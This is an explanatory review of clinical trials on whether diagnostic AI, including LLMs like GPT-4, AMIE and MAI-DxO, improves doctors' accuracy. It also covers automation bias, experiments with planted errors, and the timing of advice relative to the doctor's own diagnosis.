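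All these counts assume that the researchers know which answer is right. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much this matters by marking the same answers twice. In their study, 51 high-school students with no medical training looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an imperfect AI. The students' accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate clinicians would be, but the marking problem would be the same.

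AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, measured against the labels in the public database that the X-rays came from. A panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the images independently and judged 23 of the 50 to be indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could easily be chance. Whether the students seemed to rely too much on the AI also depended on how the researchers treated the indeterminate images.

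The AI had learned from labels in the same database. If those labels contain a consistent mistake, an AI may learn it, and a reader who gives up a better answer to follow the AI will then count as corrected. Yi and colleagues used only images on which two otologists had independently agreed. This makes the reference more reliable but excludes eardrums that specialists disagree about, on which both the AI and the clinicians would probably have done worse.

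## Do language models make doctors more accurate on written cases?

Language models usually make doctors more accurate on written cases, although the best-known trial found no clear benefit. Doctors who use a model tend to do worse than the model alone.

The biggest practical change from the older programs is what the doctor has to enter. A doctor using QMR had to choose which findings to enter and could leave out important ones. With an LLM, the doctor can paste in the whole page about the woman with the lung clot, then ask why the model put pulmonary embolism first or what would count against it. The doctor gets reasons in prose, whereas the older programs mainly returned a list.

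Doctors' conversations with language models are usually short. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) gave American internists a chat window for AMIE, Google's medical LLM, with the case text already loaded. The internists typed a median of two questions per case, about ten words each, and a typical answer was about 200 words. They took about seven minutes to revise their diagnoses, compared with 22 minutes for participants who used Iliad or QMR in the 1999 trial.

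### The GPT-4 trial

Goh and colleagues ran their trial in late 2023 with 50 American physicians, about half of them residents. Half of the 50 had GPT-4 as well as the usual references. A typical physician finished five of the six cases in the hour allowed.

The median score on the points rubric was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so GPT-4 might have raised scores a little but is unlikely to have raised them a lot, and it didn't clearly save time.

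The researchers also gave the six cases to GPT-4 alone, three times each, and its median score was 92%. After adjustment, that was 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The estimate is rough, because it depends on 18 answers to six cases, and the confidence interval runs from 2 to 30 points. The result was still surprising, because half the physicians could use the same model and scored far below 92%.

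### Why didn't the doctors match the model?

The physicians may have prompted GPT-4 poorly. The researchers had refined their prompt and gave the model every question on the answer form. The physicians had no training in prompting, and nine of the 25 with access had used an LLM at most once before. Or the physicians may have received good suggestions from GPT-4 but stuck with their own ideas.

The rubric may also favor the way a model writes. Of its 19 points, 12 are for listing findings for and against three diagnoses, and only two are for the final diagnosis. GPT-4 alone scored about three points higher per case than the physicians who used it. A physician with the right diagnosis could easily lose that many by typing brief notes in a hurry. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure why the physicians fell short, so any explanation was a guess at that stage.

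Later trials somewhat support the idea that prompting was a problem. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), physicians pasted the same six cases into a customized GPT-4 and scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% without it.

In a separate trial from the one with planted errors, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) found a much larger difference among 60 physicians in Pakistan (*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*). To take part, physicians needed at least ten hours of training, including practice in writing prompts and judging the output, according to the trial's registry entry, Veeva's *the impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among medical doctors*. They then worked through up to six cases in 75 minutes, with or without an LLM (GPT-4o, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi teaches).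 Physicians with the LLM averaged 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2).

Both groups had the training, so the trial shows how GPT-4o affected trained physicians' scores but not what the training added, though Qazi and colleagues say the result underscores the need for AI education. The trained physicians with GPT-4o did not score higher than the untrained Americans with GPT-4, who had a median of 76%. The large difference is between the physicians without a model, who scored 43% in Pakistan and 74% in the United States. The graders were different and the cases may have been too, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But the Pakistani trial was open to provisionally registered doctors, who are usually just out of medical school, and a group that starts with lower scores has more room to improve.

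A smaller experiment fits this pattern. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians diagnosed five cases of rare blood diseases. Hematologists did significantly better than other physicians before seeing an LLM's suggestions, but the differences between the groups were no longer significant afterward. Each level of experience had only seven physicians, so a remaining difference could easily have gone undetected.

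### Hard cases from a medical journal

McDuff and colleagues recorded each clinician's answers before and after help, which gives better evidence of whether doctors ignored good suggestions. They used 302 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as diagnostic puzzles. Two of their 20 internists read each case and listed three to ten possible diagnoses without help. Each then revised their own list, one using internet search and other references, and the other using AMIE with the same references available.

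The table shows how often the correct diagnosis was on the list. The totals before and after help are calculated from the published percentages.

| | With AMIE | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right before help | 94 | 109 |
| Gained | 73 | 37 |
| Lost | 11 | 12 |
| Right after help | 156 | 134 |
| Gained, as a share of wrong first lists | 35% | 19% |
| Lost, as a share of right first lists | 12% | 11% |

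AMIE helped more than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says clinicians got 51.7% of cases right with AMIE and 36.1% without it, but 36.1% appears to be the search group's starting score. The clinicians who used AMIE started at about 31%, so they gained about 21 points, compared with eight for those who used search.

Most of this advantage came from including the correct diagnosis somewhere on the list. Clinicians ranked it first about as often after using AMIE (25.2% of lists) as after search (24.3%). Lists also grew with AMIE, from typically six diagnoses to eight, and a longer list is more likely to include the correct one.

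AMIE alone listed the correct diagnosis in 59% of cases. It may have memorized some of them, since all had been published, but it still listed the correct diagnosis in 55% of the 56 cases that had no overlap with its training text. AMIE was also at a disadvantage because it received only the text of each case, while the clinicians could also see the scans and tables.

In at least 21 cases, AMIE's own list must have included the correct diagnosis when the list of the clinician using it did not. The true number is probably higher, because clinicians would have got some cases right that AMIE missed. In interviews, clinicians said they had tended to stay with their first ideas, and McDuff and colleagues suggest that writing those ideas down beforehand may have made this worse. But some clinicians also said their follow-up questions could lead AMIE toward a wrong conclusion, so in some of these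 cases the clinician may never have seen the right suggestion.

The next table compares the three main trials. The last column shows how far access to the model moved doctors' scores from their unaided level toward the model's score when it worked alone. It uses adjusted differences for the first two trials.

| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
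|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | About 1/8 |
| Qazi and colleagues | 43% | 71% | 83% | About 7/10 |
| McDuff and colleagues | 31% | 52% | 59% | About 3/4 |

The figure for McDuff and colleagues overstates the benefit because their clinicians had no references at first. AMIE closed only about half of the gap when measured from the search group's final 44%. Even so, doctors benefited much more from a model when they had been taught to use it or had the case loaded for them than when they only had access to it. This suggests that poor prompting was an important reason for the disappointing result in 2024.

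Good prompting doesn't always make a language model's advice helpful. Spitzer and colleagues prepared GPT-4's advice for their radiologists, so the radiologists didn't have to prompt it themselves. Accuracy rose by 5.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 11.8) when the advice was a plain answer and by 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) when it was a list of five diagnoses, so neither format clearly helped. GPT-4 itself was right on 65% of these cases, which must have limited how much it could help.

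The rubric can't be the whole explanation either, because McDuff and colleagues checked only whether the correct diagnosis was on the list, and AMIE alone still did better than the clinicians who used it. But the rubric may have understated GPT-4's benefit in the 2024 trial. When Goh and colleagues looked only at whether the final diagnosis was at least partly correct, the odds were 1.9 times as high for physicians with GPT-4. The confidence interval was 0.9 to 4.0, so this could be chance, but it looks more promising than the two-point difference on the rubric.

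### What happens when the trials are pooled

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten studies that compared clinicians with and without an LLM. Only two could be combined to estimate the effect on accuracy. Clinicians with an LLM were right 1.59 times as often as those without, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so we can conclude almost nothing about the size of the effect or even its direction.

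Two studies that used points scales gave a clearer average, a gain of 4.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 9.1). Wang and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range where a new study's result would probably fall. It runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, wide enough to include both the 2 points in the American trial and the 27.5 in Pakistan. A hospital would be unwise to plan around the average, since the effect seems to depend so much on the doctors, the cases and how the doctors use the model.

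Some of the ten studies also tested the model alone, and clinicians using the model did not always do better than the model by itself. This casts doubt on the common assumption that a doctor checking a model's work must improve on it. The search for studies ended in June 2025, and models have become much stronger since then.

### Models alone in 2026

The strongest recent result comes from Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Science*. The system, MAI-DxO, uses LLMs to simulate a panel of doctors who discuss the case and decide what to do next. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and online references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians without references were right in 22% of cases. On more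 typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

These cases also came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the test was closer to a consultation than the earlier trials were. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which introduced the test, describes a separate language model that holds the case file and releases information on request. The doctor or system must decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. In the lung-clot case, the doctor or system would learn about the flight only by asking about something like recent travel. The 83% can't be compared directly with AMIE's 59%, because AMIE could not order more tests.

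The physicians in this comparison were generalists working individually on cases that would normally go to specialists or a team, so 36% is a poor guide to how often a hospital would diagnose them correctly. The study also didn't test physicians who were using the system. But if doctors routinely got advice from a system this accurate, they would miss many more correct diagnoses by rejecting it.

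The table shows what would happen when either the doctor or the tool is right, but not both, if their mistakes are unrelated. The accuracy figures used are close to those from Iliad, AMIE and MAI-DxO.

| Tool | Doctor right alone | Tool right alone | Only the tool right | Only the doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like Iliad | 40% | 38% | 23 in 100 cases | 25 in 100 cases |
| Like AMIE | 34% | 59% | 39 in 100 cases | 14 in 100 cases |
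| Like MAI-DxO | 36% | 83% | 53 in 100 cases | 6 in 100 cases |

A doctor who always kept her own answer in these disagreements would be right about half the time against a 1990s tool like Iliad, so she would lose little by ignoring it. She would be right about a quarter of the time against a tool like AMIE, and a tenth of the time against one like MAI-DxO, the strongest of the three. With MAI-DxO, nine out of ten of her refusals would reject a correct diagnosis.

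This also helps explain why a doctor and a model together may do worse than the model alone. Of the 59 cases where the doctor disagrees with a tool like MAI-DxO, she is right in six. If she overrules the tool 12 times, she has to catch all six of its mistakes just to do as well as someone who accepted every suggestion. If she catches only four, she gets four fewer diagnoses right than that person. In practice, the tool's mistakes would probably overlap with hers, leaving her even fewer chances to improve on it.

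Physicians did better on the emergency cases, where the same calculation implies that the doctor was right in about 18% of these disagreements. A specialist working in her own field would presumably be right more often, and so have better reason to overrule the tool.

### The missing count of lost diagnoses

The trials in Pakistan and the United States compared groups of doctors, so we can't tell from them how many correct diagnoses doctors abandoned because of the model. This makes it hard to know what to do about the two-point difference that Goh and colleagues found. If GPT-4 rarely changed doctors' diagnoses, they need a reason to take good advice more seriously. But they need to check its advice more carefully if it often changed their diagnoses and the gains and losses nearly canceled out.

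Trials with planted errors don't show how often doctors abandon a correct diagnosis when the model makes only its own mistakes.

Of the main LLM trials here, only the one by McDuff and colleagues directly reports how often clinicians dropped a correct diagnosis. Those using AMIE did so in 11 of 302 cases and those using search in 12, so AMIE doesn't seem to have made them more likely to drop a correct diagnosis than ordinary research would have. This is reassuring, but clinicians could keep up to ten diagnoses, so they had little reason to remove a correct one. A doctor who has to settle on a single diagnosis and start treatment could drop the correct one more often.

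## Do doctors follow a language model's errors, and is that automation bias?

Doctors do follow some of a language model's errors, but it is much less clear that they do so because the advice comes from a machine. The most direct test is the Pakistani trial with planted errors, which Qazi, Ali and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. Its 44 physicians had 75 minutes for six vignettes, each with an optional recommendation from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained errors. The trial's public registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify.

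### What the errors cost on the cases that had them

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that physicians given error-free advice made the correct diagnosis their top choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for physicians whose advice had errors planted in three of the six cases. The 76.1% includes the three cases without errors. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, it was right on only about 62% of the cases with errors, 29 percentage points below the first group. The same calculation using the points rubric also gives about 62%, down from 85%.

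These figures are rough. The researchers' statistical adjustment makes both gaps larger, and the same reasoning then gives drops of about 37 points for the top choice and 28 for the rubric. Physicians who caught one error may also have stopped trusting the good advice, which would have lowered their scores on the cases without errors.

Based on the figure in NEJM Clinician, about 30% of the physicians never consulted GPT-4o, so its errors could hardly have misled them. If those physicians were otherwise like the rest, the overall 29-point drop would be about 41 points among those who did consult it. Rubric scores also varied much more in the group with errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, compared with 19.7), as you would expect if the errors made some answers much worse and barely affected others.

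These drops are all measured against results with correct advice, so part of each comes from missing the help that correct advice gives. The trial had no group without access to GPT-4o, so it can't show that flawed advice was worse than none.

The closest comparison with unaided physicians comes from the other Pakistani trial by Qazi and colleagues, where trained physicians averaged 42.6% on a points scale without a model and 71.4% with one. The physicians who received planted errors in half their cases averaged 73.3% overall and an implied 62% on the cases with errors. It is hard to believe that advice designed to mislead raised scores from 42.6% to 62%. The trial with planted errors more likely had easier cases or stronger physicians, so this comparison can't show whether advice with errors is better than none.

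The physicians' 20 hours of AI training didn't fully protect them. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), found that warning signals raised scores by 7.6 points when half of the advice had errors.

### Students who were close to guessing

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 medical students 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The students had finished their foundational courses but had not begun their main clinical rotations. A control group of 37 saw only the questions. A second group also saw a correct AI-generated explanation for each question, and a third saw a misleading one of similar length and format. The misleading explanations often started from accurate premises and drew a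 false conclusion.

The table breaks down the students' answers. It uses percentages from Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the trial, and the last two rows are calculated from them.

| Share of all answers | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| The wrong option that the misleading explanation promoted | 20% | 23% | 64% |
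| Any other wrong option | 59% | 54% | 27% |

Misleading explanations more than halved the share of correct answers, a loss of 12 points. The share of students choosing the wrong answer that the explanations promoted rose by 44 points. Most of that gain must have come from students who would otherwise have picked a different wrong answer, so the drop in correct answers greatly understates the explanations' effect.

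The students without explanations seem to have been mostly guessing. If each question had five options, someone choosing at random would be right 20% of the time, and any particular wrong option would account for a quarter of the wrong answers. These students' figures were 21% and 25%. So the trial shows how easily a plausible explanation can influence people who don't know the answer, but it doesn't show that one would change the mind of a doctor who does.

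Teng and colleagues conclude that the harm from AI falsehoods was "more potent and robust" than the benefit from correct guidance. The asymmetry is real but puzzling. If students had simply deferred to the AI, they would have followed the correct explanations as readily as the misleading ones, and their accuracy with correct explanations would have risen sharply, but it rose by only two points. One possible reason is that the misleading explanations, which the researchers built around a particular option, pointed to that option more clearly than the correct explanations pointed to the right answer.

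Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) offer a different reason in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, an editorial in the journal that published the trial. They note that the students were unsupervised and were taking an artificial test, and that learners may gain only shallow knowledge from fluent, ready-made answers. This might well explain why students learn little from such explanations, but it explains less well why they failed to pick the option that the explanation in front of them supported.

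The wording of an error also mattered a great deal. On the questions with the most persuasive misleading explanations, 82% of students who saw the explanation chose the option it promoted, compared with 18% of those who saw no explanation. On the questions with less persuasive explanations, the figures were 42% and 23%. Every explanation was attributed to the same source, so the source can't account for the difference between the two sets of questions.

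Results were better in a more ordinary classroom exercise. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, used an AI chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy scores improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students with low initial scores benefited most, though some would probably have done better on a second attempt anyway.

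Hayden and colleagues also asked how much the AI had influenced each student's reasoning. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated its influence higher than students whose accuracy didn't change. The researchers take this as a sign that students couldn't reliably tell helpful from harmful influence, which they call consistent with automation bias.

The students' ratings confirm that the AI changed their minds, but they are weak evidence of how it did so. A student who has just changed her ranking after talking to a chatbot will naturally say that it influenced her, whether she accepted its suggestion without thinking or went back to the case, weighed the suggestion and reached the wrong conclusion.

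### Would the same error mislead if a person had made it?

The registry entry for the Pakistani trial uses the gap in scores to measure automation bias, "with greater score disparities indicating stronger automation bias". Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so a fall in scores after wrong advice need not reflect automation bias.

If a senior colleague had written "probably pneumonia" at the top of the page for the woman with the lung clot, some doctors would have dropped pulmonary embolism from their lists. Nobody would blame automation for that mistake. A doctor who makes the same mistake after reading those words from GPT-4o might be making it for the same reason.

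To test whether doctors follow a language model's errors because of automation bias, researchers would have to give doctors identical wrong advice, telling some that it came from a language model and others that it came from a doctor of similar ability. A third group, given no advice, would show how many doctors make the mistake by themselves. Suppose 20% of doctors miss a blood clot unaided, and 50% miss it after reading the wrong advice, whichever source they were told. The advice has then misled 30 doctors in 100, and the AI label has added nothing. If instead 65% missed it when they thought the advice came from an AI, and 50% when they thought it came from a doctor, the AI label would account for 15 of the 45 extra misses per 100 doctors.

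Even this experiment would answer only part of the question. Automation bias is also supposed to involve accepting advice instead of checking, and a doctor can also stop checking because she trusts a colleague. To detect whether she has stopped checking, researchers would have to record what she does after reading the advice, such as whether she reopens the X-ray or looks anything up.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared advice labelled as coming from an AI with advice labelled as coming from a human expert, but had no group working without advice. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training than radiologists in reading them. Each participant saw eight cases, with an X-ray, a short history, and written findings with a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was right in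 six cases and wrong in two, chosen at random. Human experts had prepared all the advice.

The researchers told some participants that the advice came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They described both as performing at the level of experts in the field.

The table shows roughly how often the doctors accepted the suggested diagnosis, either unchanged or slightly modified. These rates are calculated from the published results.

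| Doctors | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 90% | 50% |
| Internal and emergency medicine | 75% | 62% |

Gaube and colleagues present these results as diagnostic accuracy, but they counted any rejection of wrong advice as a correct diagnosis, even if the doctor then gave a different wrong diagnosis. True accuracy after wrong advice was therefore probably lower than the 50% and 38% this scoring produced.

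The label made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point quality scale when they thought it came from an AI, but they did not follow it significantly less. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that radiologists who say they are skeptical of AI will resist its mistakes.

This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect of the label. In both groups, the odds of a correct answer differed between the two labels by a factor of about 1.4. That difference could easily be due to chance, but if it were real, it would change the accuracy of a doctor who was right half the time by about eight percentage points.

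Gaube and colleagues also report that 28% of radiologists accepted both pieces of wrong advice, a group they describe as susceptible, and that another 28% rejected both. But if every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting each wrong suggestion, 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both by chance. These figures are therefore weak evidence that some radiologists are much more gullible than others, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would be misled.

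The cases made more of a difference. Wrong advice was especially harmful on two X-rays where the abnormality was in a place that readers often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. Some errors were more convincing than others, as with Teng's explanations.

### Does fluent prose make it worse?

Gaube and colleagues used advice that consisted of a short list of findings and a diagnosis. A language model writes confident-sounding paragraphs and can produce arguments for them when a doctor objects, so it might mislead doctors more than a colleague's brief note would. Sánchez calls this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

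A 2026 experiment suggests that doctors may be fairly resistant to fluent explanations. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that explanations from a language model raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale, and this resistance increased with clinical experience.

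That seems to contradict the Pakistani trial, where physicians given advice with planted errors did clearly worse than colleagues given correct advice. The errors in that trial may have been harder to spot. The comparison group may also matter, because the same physicians' scores might look respectable compared with those of colleagues who had no advice.

### When doctors and models make the same mistake

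A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as a language model hasn't necessarily followed it. The woman with the lung clot has a cough, a fever and a hazy X-ray, which could lead a doctor and a model to diagnose pneumonia independently. If researchers study only doctors who saw the model's answer, they will count every such coincidence as overreliance.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a way around this. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a version of GPT-4o. A separate AI assistant listened to the conversation and suggested diagnoses and questions. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, the physician could see the suggestions. In the other 120, the assistant still produced suggestions, but the physician never saw them.

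The next table shows how often the physician's first diagnosis matched what the assistant listed as likely. The totals in the second row assume that the assistant's suggestion was right in every consultation where the researchers did not class it as wrong.

| | Suggestions shown | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant wrong, physician gave the same wrong diagnosis | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
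| Assistant right, physician gave the same right diagnosis | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it made the same error 57% of the time, compared with 40% for physicians who couldn't see it. At the 40% rate, about 21 of the 29 matching errors among physicians who saw the suggestions would have happened anyway. The display might have caused about eight of them, which is roughly six in every 100 consultations with the assistant.

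Even those eight are uncertain, because the adjusted difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8). The interval includes zero, but also an effect larger than the 29-point drop in Pakistan. The assistant was wrong in only 98 consultations, too few to distinguish no effect from one that large.

The second row shows that seeing a right suggestion raised agreement by about 18 points, close to the 17 points for a wrong one. The physicians seem to have moved toward the assistant's answer about equally whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy still improved overall because the assistant was right more often than wrong.

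The published totals also allow a rough estimate of the harm. Physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 79 consultations with visible suggestions and 61 with hidden ones. Subtracting those that matched a correct suggestion leaves six and 14, which should be the consultations where the physician was right and the assistant wrong. By this estimate, when the assistant was wrong, physicians who saw its suggestions got the first diagnosis right about 12% of the time, compared with 30% for those who didn't. The counts are very small and the researchers did not report this comparison, but the difference is in the same direction as in their own.

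Adjusted accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.6% when the study counted a correct diagnosis anywhere in a physician's top three. For the first diagnosis alone, it rose from 47.8% to 57%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Under the top-three rule, a physician can list the assistant's wrong suggestion first and still be scored as correct if she keeps her own correct diagnosis below it.

The 40% overlap may be so high partly because the assistant worked only from what it heard, and the physician chose what to ask. As with QMR, a physician who suspected the wrong disease could give the assistant a one-sided account, and the two would then agree without any copying.

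Visible suggestions also complicate the comparison because they could change the physician's next question, and the answer could change the next suggestion. So although the researchers assigned the consultations at random, the ones in which the assistant went wrong were not quite the same kind in the two conditions.

In the trial by Teng and colleagues, which used planted errors, 64% of answers matched the error when students saw it and 20% when they didn't, a much wider gap than in Madrid. The students' inexperience presumably accounts for some of the difference. But researchers can also plant errors that few people would make unprompted, whereas a real model's errors are often ones its users were about to make themselves.

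Visible suggestions lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on the easiest quarter of the Spanish cases and raised it by 43.9 points on the hardest quarter. The drop on the easiest cases is the most worrying result, but the researchers rightly treat these findings as exploratory, because they calculated each case's difficulty from the unaided physicians' results in the same study. If those few physicians all happened to get a case right, it would count as easy, and physicians with the assistant could only match them or do worse.

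One of the study's three authors, Manuel Pinilla, works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant and provided the license to use it. The adjudicators who marked the diagnoses did not know which physicians had seen suggestions, and the researchers have published their data and code, so there was limited opportunity to bias the marking. A bigger concern is that physicians could not look anything up in either condition, which probably made the assistant seem more useful than it would be to a doctor with a reference book or search engine.

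## Should advice come before or after the doctor's own diagnosis?

Neither order has worked better in every experiment. Clinicians usually follow advice more when they see it before making a diagnosis, which helps if the advice is right and does harm if it is wrong. Once they have settled on a single diagnosis, they tend to keep it, although they readily add suggestions to a list of possible diagnoses.

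The argument for early advice starts from how quickly doctors form ideas. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) cites research from the 1970s in which physicians thought of one or a few possible diagnoses within the first seconds of a consultation. Those ideas then influence what the physician asks and how she interprets the answers. A doctor who thinks of pneumonia as soon as the woman with the lung clot mentions her cough may never ask about recent travel. If a program suggests pulmonary embolism at that point, the doctor can still ask. By the end of the consultation, she may have stopped looking for other diagnoses, and nobody will have entered the woman's flight into the program.

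The argument for giving advice after the doctor's own diagnosis is that a doctor who sees the program's answer first may never form her own. She may look for findings that fit the suggestion and stop when she has enough of them. If she answers first, a disagreement with the program is a useful sign that the case needs another look, though she may ignore it.

In many of the before-and-after experiments described so far, researchers gave the advice after the doctor's initial diagnosis because they needed to record that diagnosis. Their counts of gained and lost diagnoses may therefore poorly predict what happens in a hospital where the AI's reading is on the screen when the doctor opens the case.

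### Early lists for family doctors

*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians* (Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues, 2015) repeated in Greece a British trial that had compared early and late advice. In the British trial, 297 general practitioners (GPs) each diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. In every case, a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms. One patient, like the woman in the invented case, had a pulmonary embolism that could be mistaken for a chest infection.

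The GPs read a short introduction to each patient and then asked any questions they liked over the phone, while a researcher sent the answers to their screens. One group got no advice. The early group saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, before asking anything, and the list stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. The late group first entered a diagnosis and a plan, then saw the diagnoses that their questions had not yet ruled out. They could then ask more questions and change their diagnosis or plan.

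| Group | Correct diagnoses | Odds of a correct diagnosis, relative to no advice (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 63% | |
| Early list | 69% | 1.31 (1.03 to 1.66) |
| Late list | 65% | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.37) |

The early list produced about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients. The GPs who saw it did not ask more questions or take noticeably longer. The evidence that early advice was better than late advice is weaker, because the two groups differed by only four percentage points and their confidence intervals overlap (66% to 73% for early advice and 62% to 70% for late advice).

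The early list was also better than a real program's list would be. The researchers built it from DXplain's suggestions, two GPs checked it, and it always included the correct diagnosis. The trial therefore could not measure how much harm wrong advice would do. A program working only from the patient's record and main complaint will sometimes leave out the right disease, and an early list might then lead the doctor to ask about other diseases instead.

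In the Greek trial, 150 family physicians diagnosed the same nine patients. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.67 times as high with an early list as without one (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.31). As in Britain, physicians in the late group rarely changed their diagnoses. Across the two trials combined, the odds were 1.40 times as high with an early list, which would raise a doctor's accuracy from 63% to about 70%. The Greek result is good evidence that early lists help doctors in different health systems, but weaker evidence that they help with other patients, because both trials used the same cases.

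It isn't clear why the early list helped. Seeing alternatives may make doctors less sure of their first idea, so that they look further before deciding. Kourtidis and colleagues tested this explanation in three online experiments with British family physicians and found little support for it. In the first, physicians saw extra, ambiguous information about the patient. Their certainty about their initial diagnosis then fell by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale if they had seen a list and 0.72 if they hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second, physicians could request up to seven more facts about the patient, and they asked for an average of 4.4 with a list and 4.2 without. They also thought these facts, which the researchers had chosen to be neutral, supported their initial diagnosis more strongly when they had seen a list.

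The researchers suspected that physicians were finding their own diagnosis on the list and taking it as confirmation. For the third experiment, they recruited new physicians and removed the most likely diagnosis from the list. Among physicians who had initially given that diagnosis, 9.4% changed their minds when the list included it and 18.9% when it didn't. But 18% changed their minds with no list, so even the list without their diagnosis didn't make them more open to alternatives. Since the new facts were neutral, keeping the first diagnosis was often reasonable, and the experiment doesn't show that the reassurance made anyone less accurate. It might do so in a misleading case, where a doctor who suspects pneumonia in the woman with the lung clot could see both pneumonia and embolism on a list and become more confident in pneumonia.

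However, physicians in all three experiments typed in a diagnosis before the list appeared, which the early groups in the British and Greek trials did not have to do. The lists came before the physicians had all the information, but after they had committed to an answer. The weak effects may just be further evidence that doctors hold on to a diagnosis once they have written it down.

### Isabel after one sentence or after the whole case

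Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021), in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, got a different result with a real program. They gave 190 Canadian medical students, residents and practicing physicians the eight easiest and eight hardest cases from the 1999 trial of Iliad and QMR. For each case, participants first saw only the patient's age, sex and main complaint (for example, a 32-year-old man with double vision and difficulty swallowing) and wrote an initial list of diagnoses.

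The early group then used Isabel, revised their lists, read the rest of the case and revised them again. The correct diagnosis was on 12% of their lists at first, 19% after Isabel and 25% at the end. The late group read the whole case before using Isabel. The correct diagnosis was on 11% of their lists at first, 21% after they read the case and 30% after Isabel. The late group's final figure was five percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1 to 8).

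The lists the late group made just before using Isabel are the closest this experiment has to an unaided result, so they are the comparison in the next table.

| Participants | Whole case, no Isabel yet | Final list, Isabel used early | Final list, Isabel used late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 13% | 24% | 26% |
| Residents | 25% | 27% | 34% |
| Practicing physicians | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| All | 21% | 25% | 30% |

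Using Isabel early seems to have helped students a great deal but not practicing physicians. Experienced physicians would probably have thought of most of its useful early suggestions anyway after reading the case. These comparisons are rough, because each group had only 30 to 37 people at each level of experience. The late group's gain may also be overstated, since it includes any benefit of looking at the list a second time.

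Differences in scoring probably explain much of the difference from the British trial. To benefit from a late list of suggestions, a GP in that trial had to replace her diagnosis. Sibbald's participants only had to add the correct diagnosis to their own list, because the researchers counted it anywhere on the list. Sibbald and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves.

The quality of the early advice also differed. The GPs' early list had been checked and always included the correct diagnosis, while Isabel's early suggestions were based on a single complaint. Isabel's database included the correct diagnosis for all 16 cases, but a complaint like double vision fits so many diseases that the right one may not have been among its suggestions. The late group could enter findings from the whole case into Isabel.

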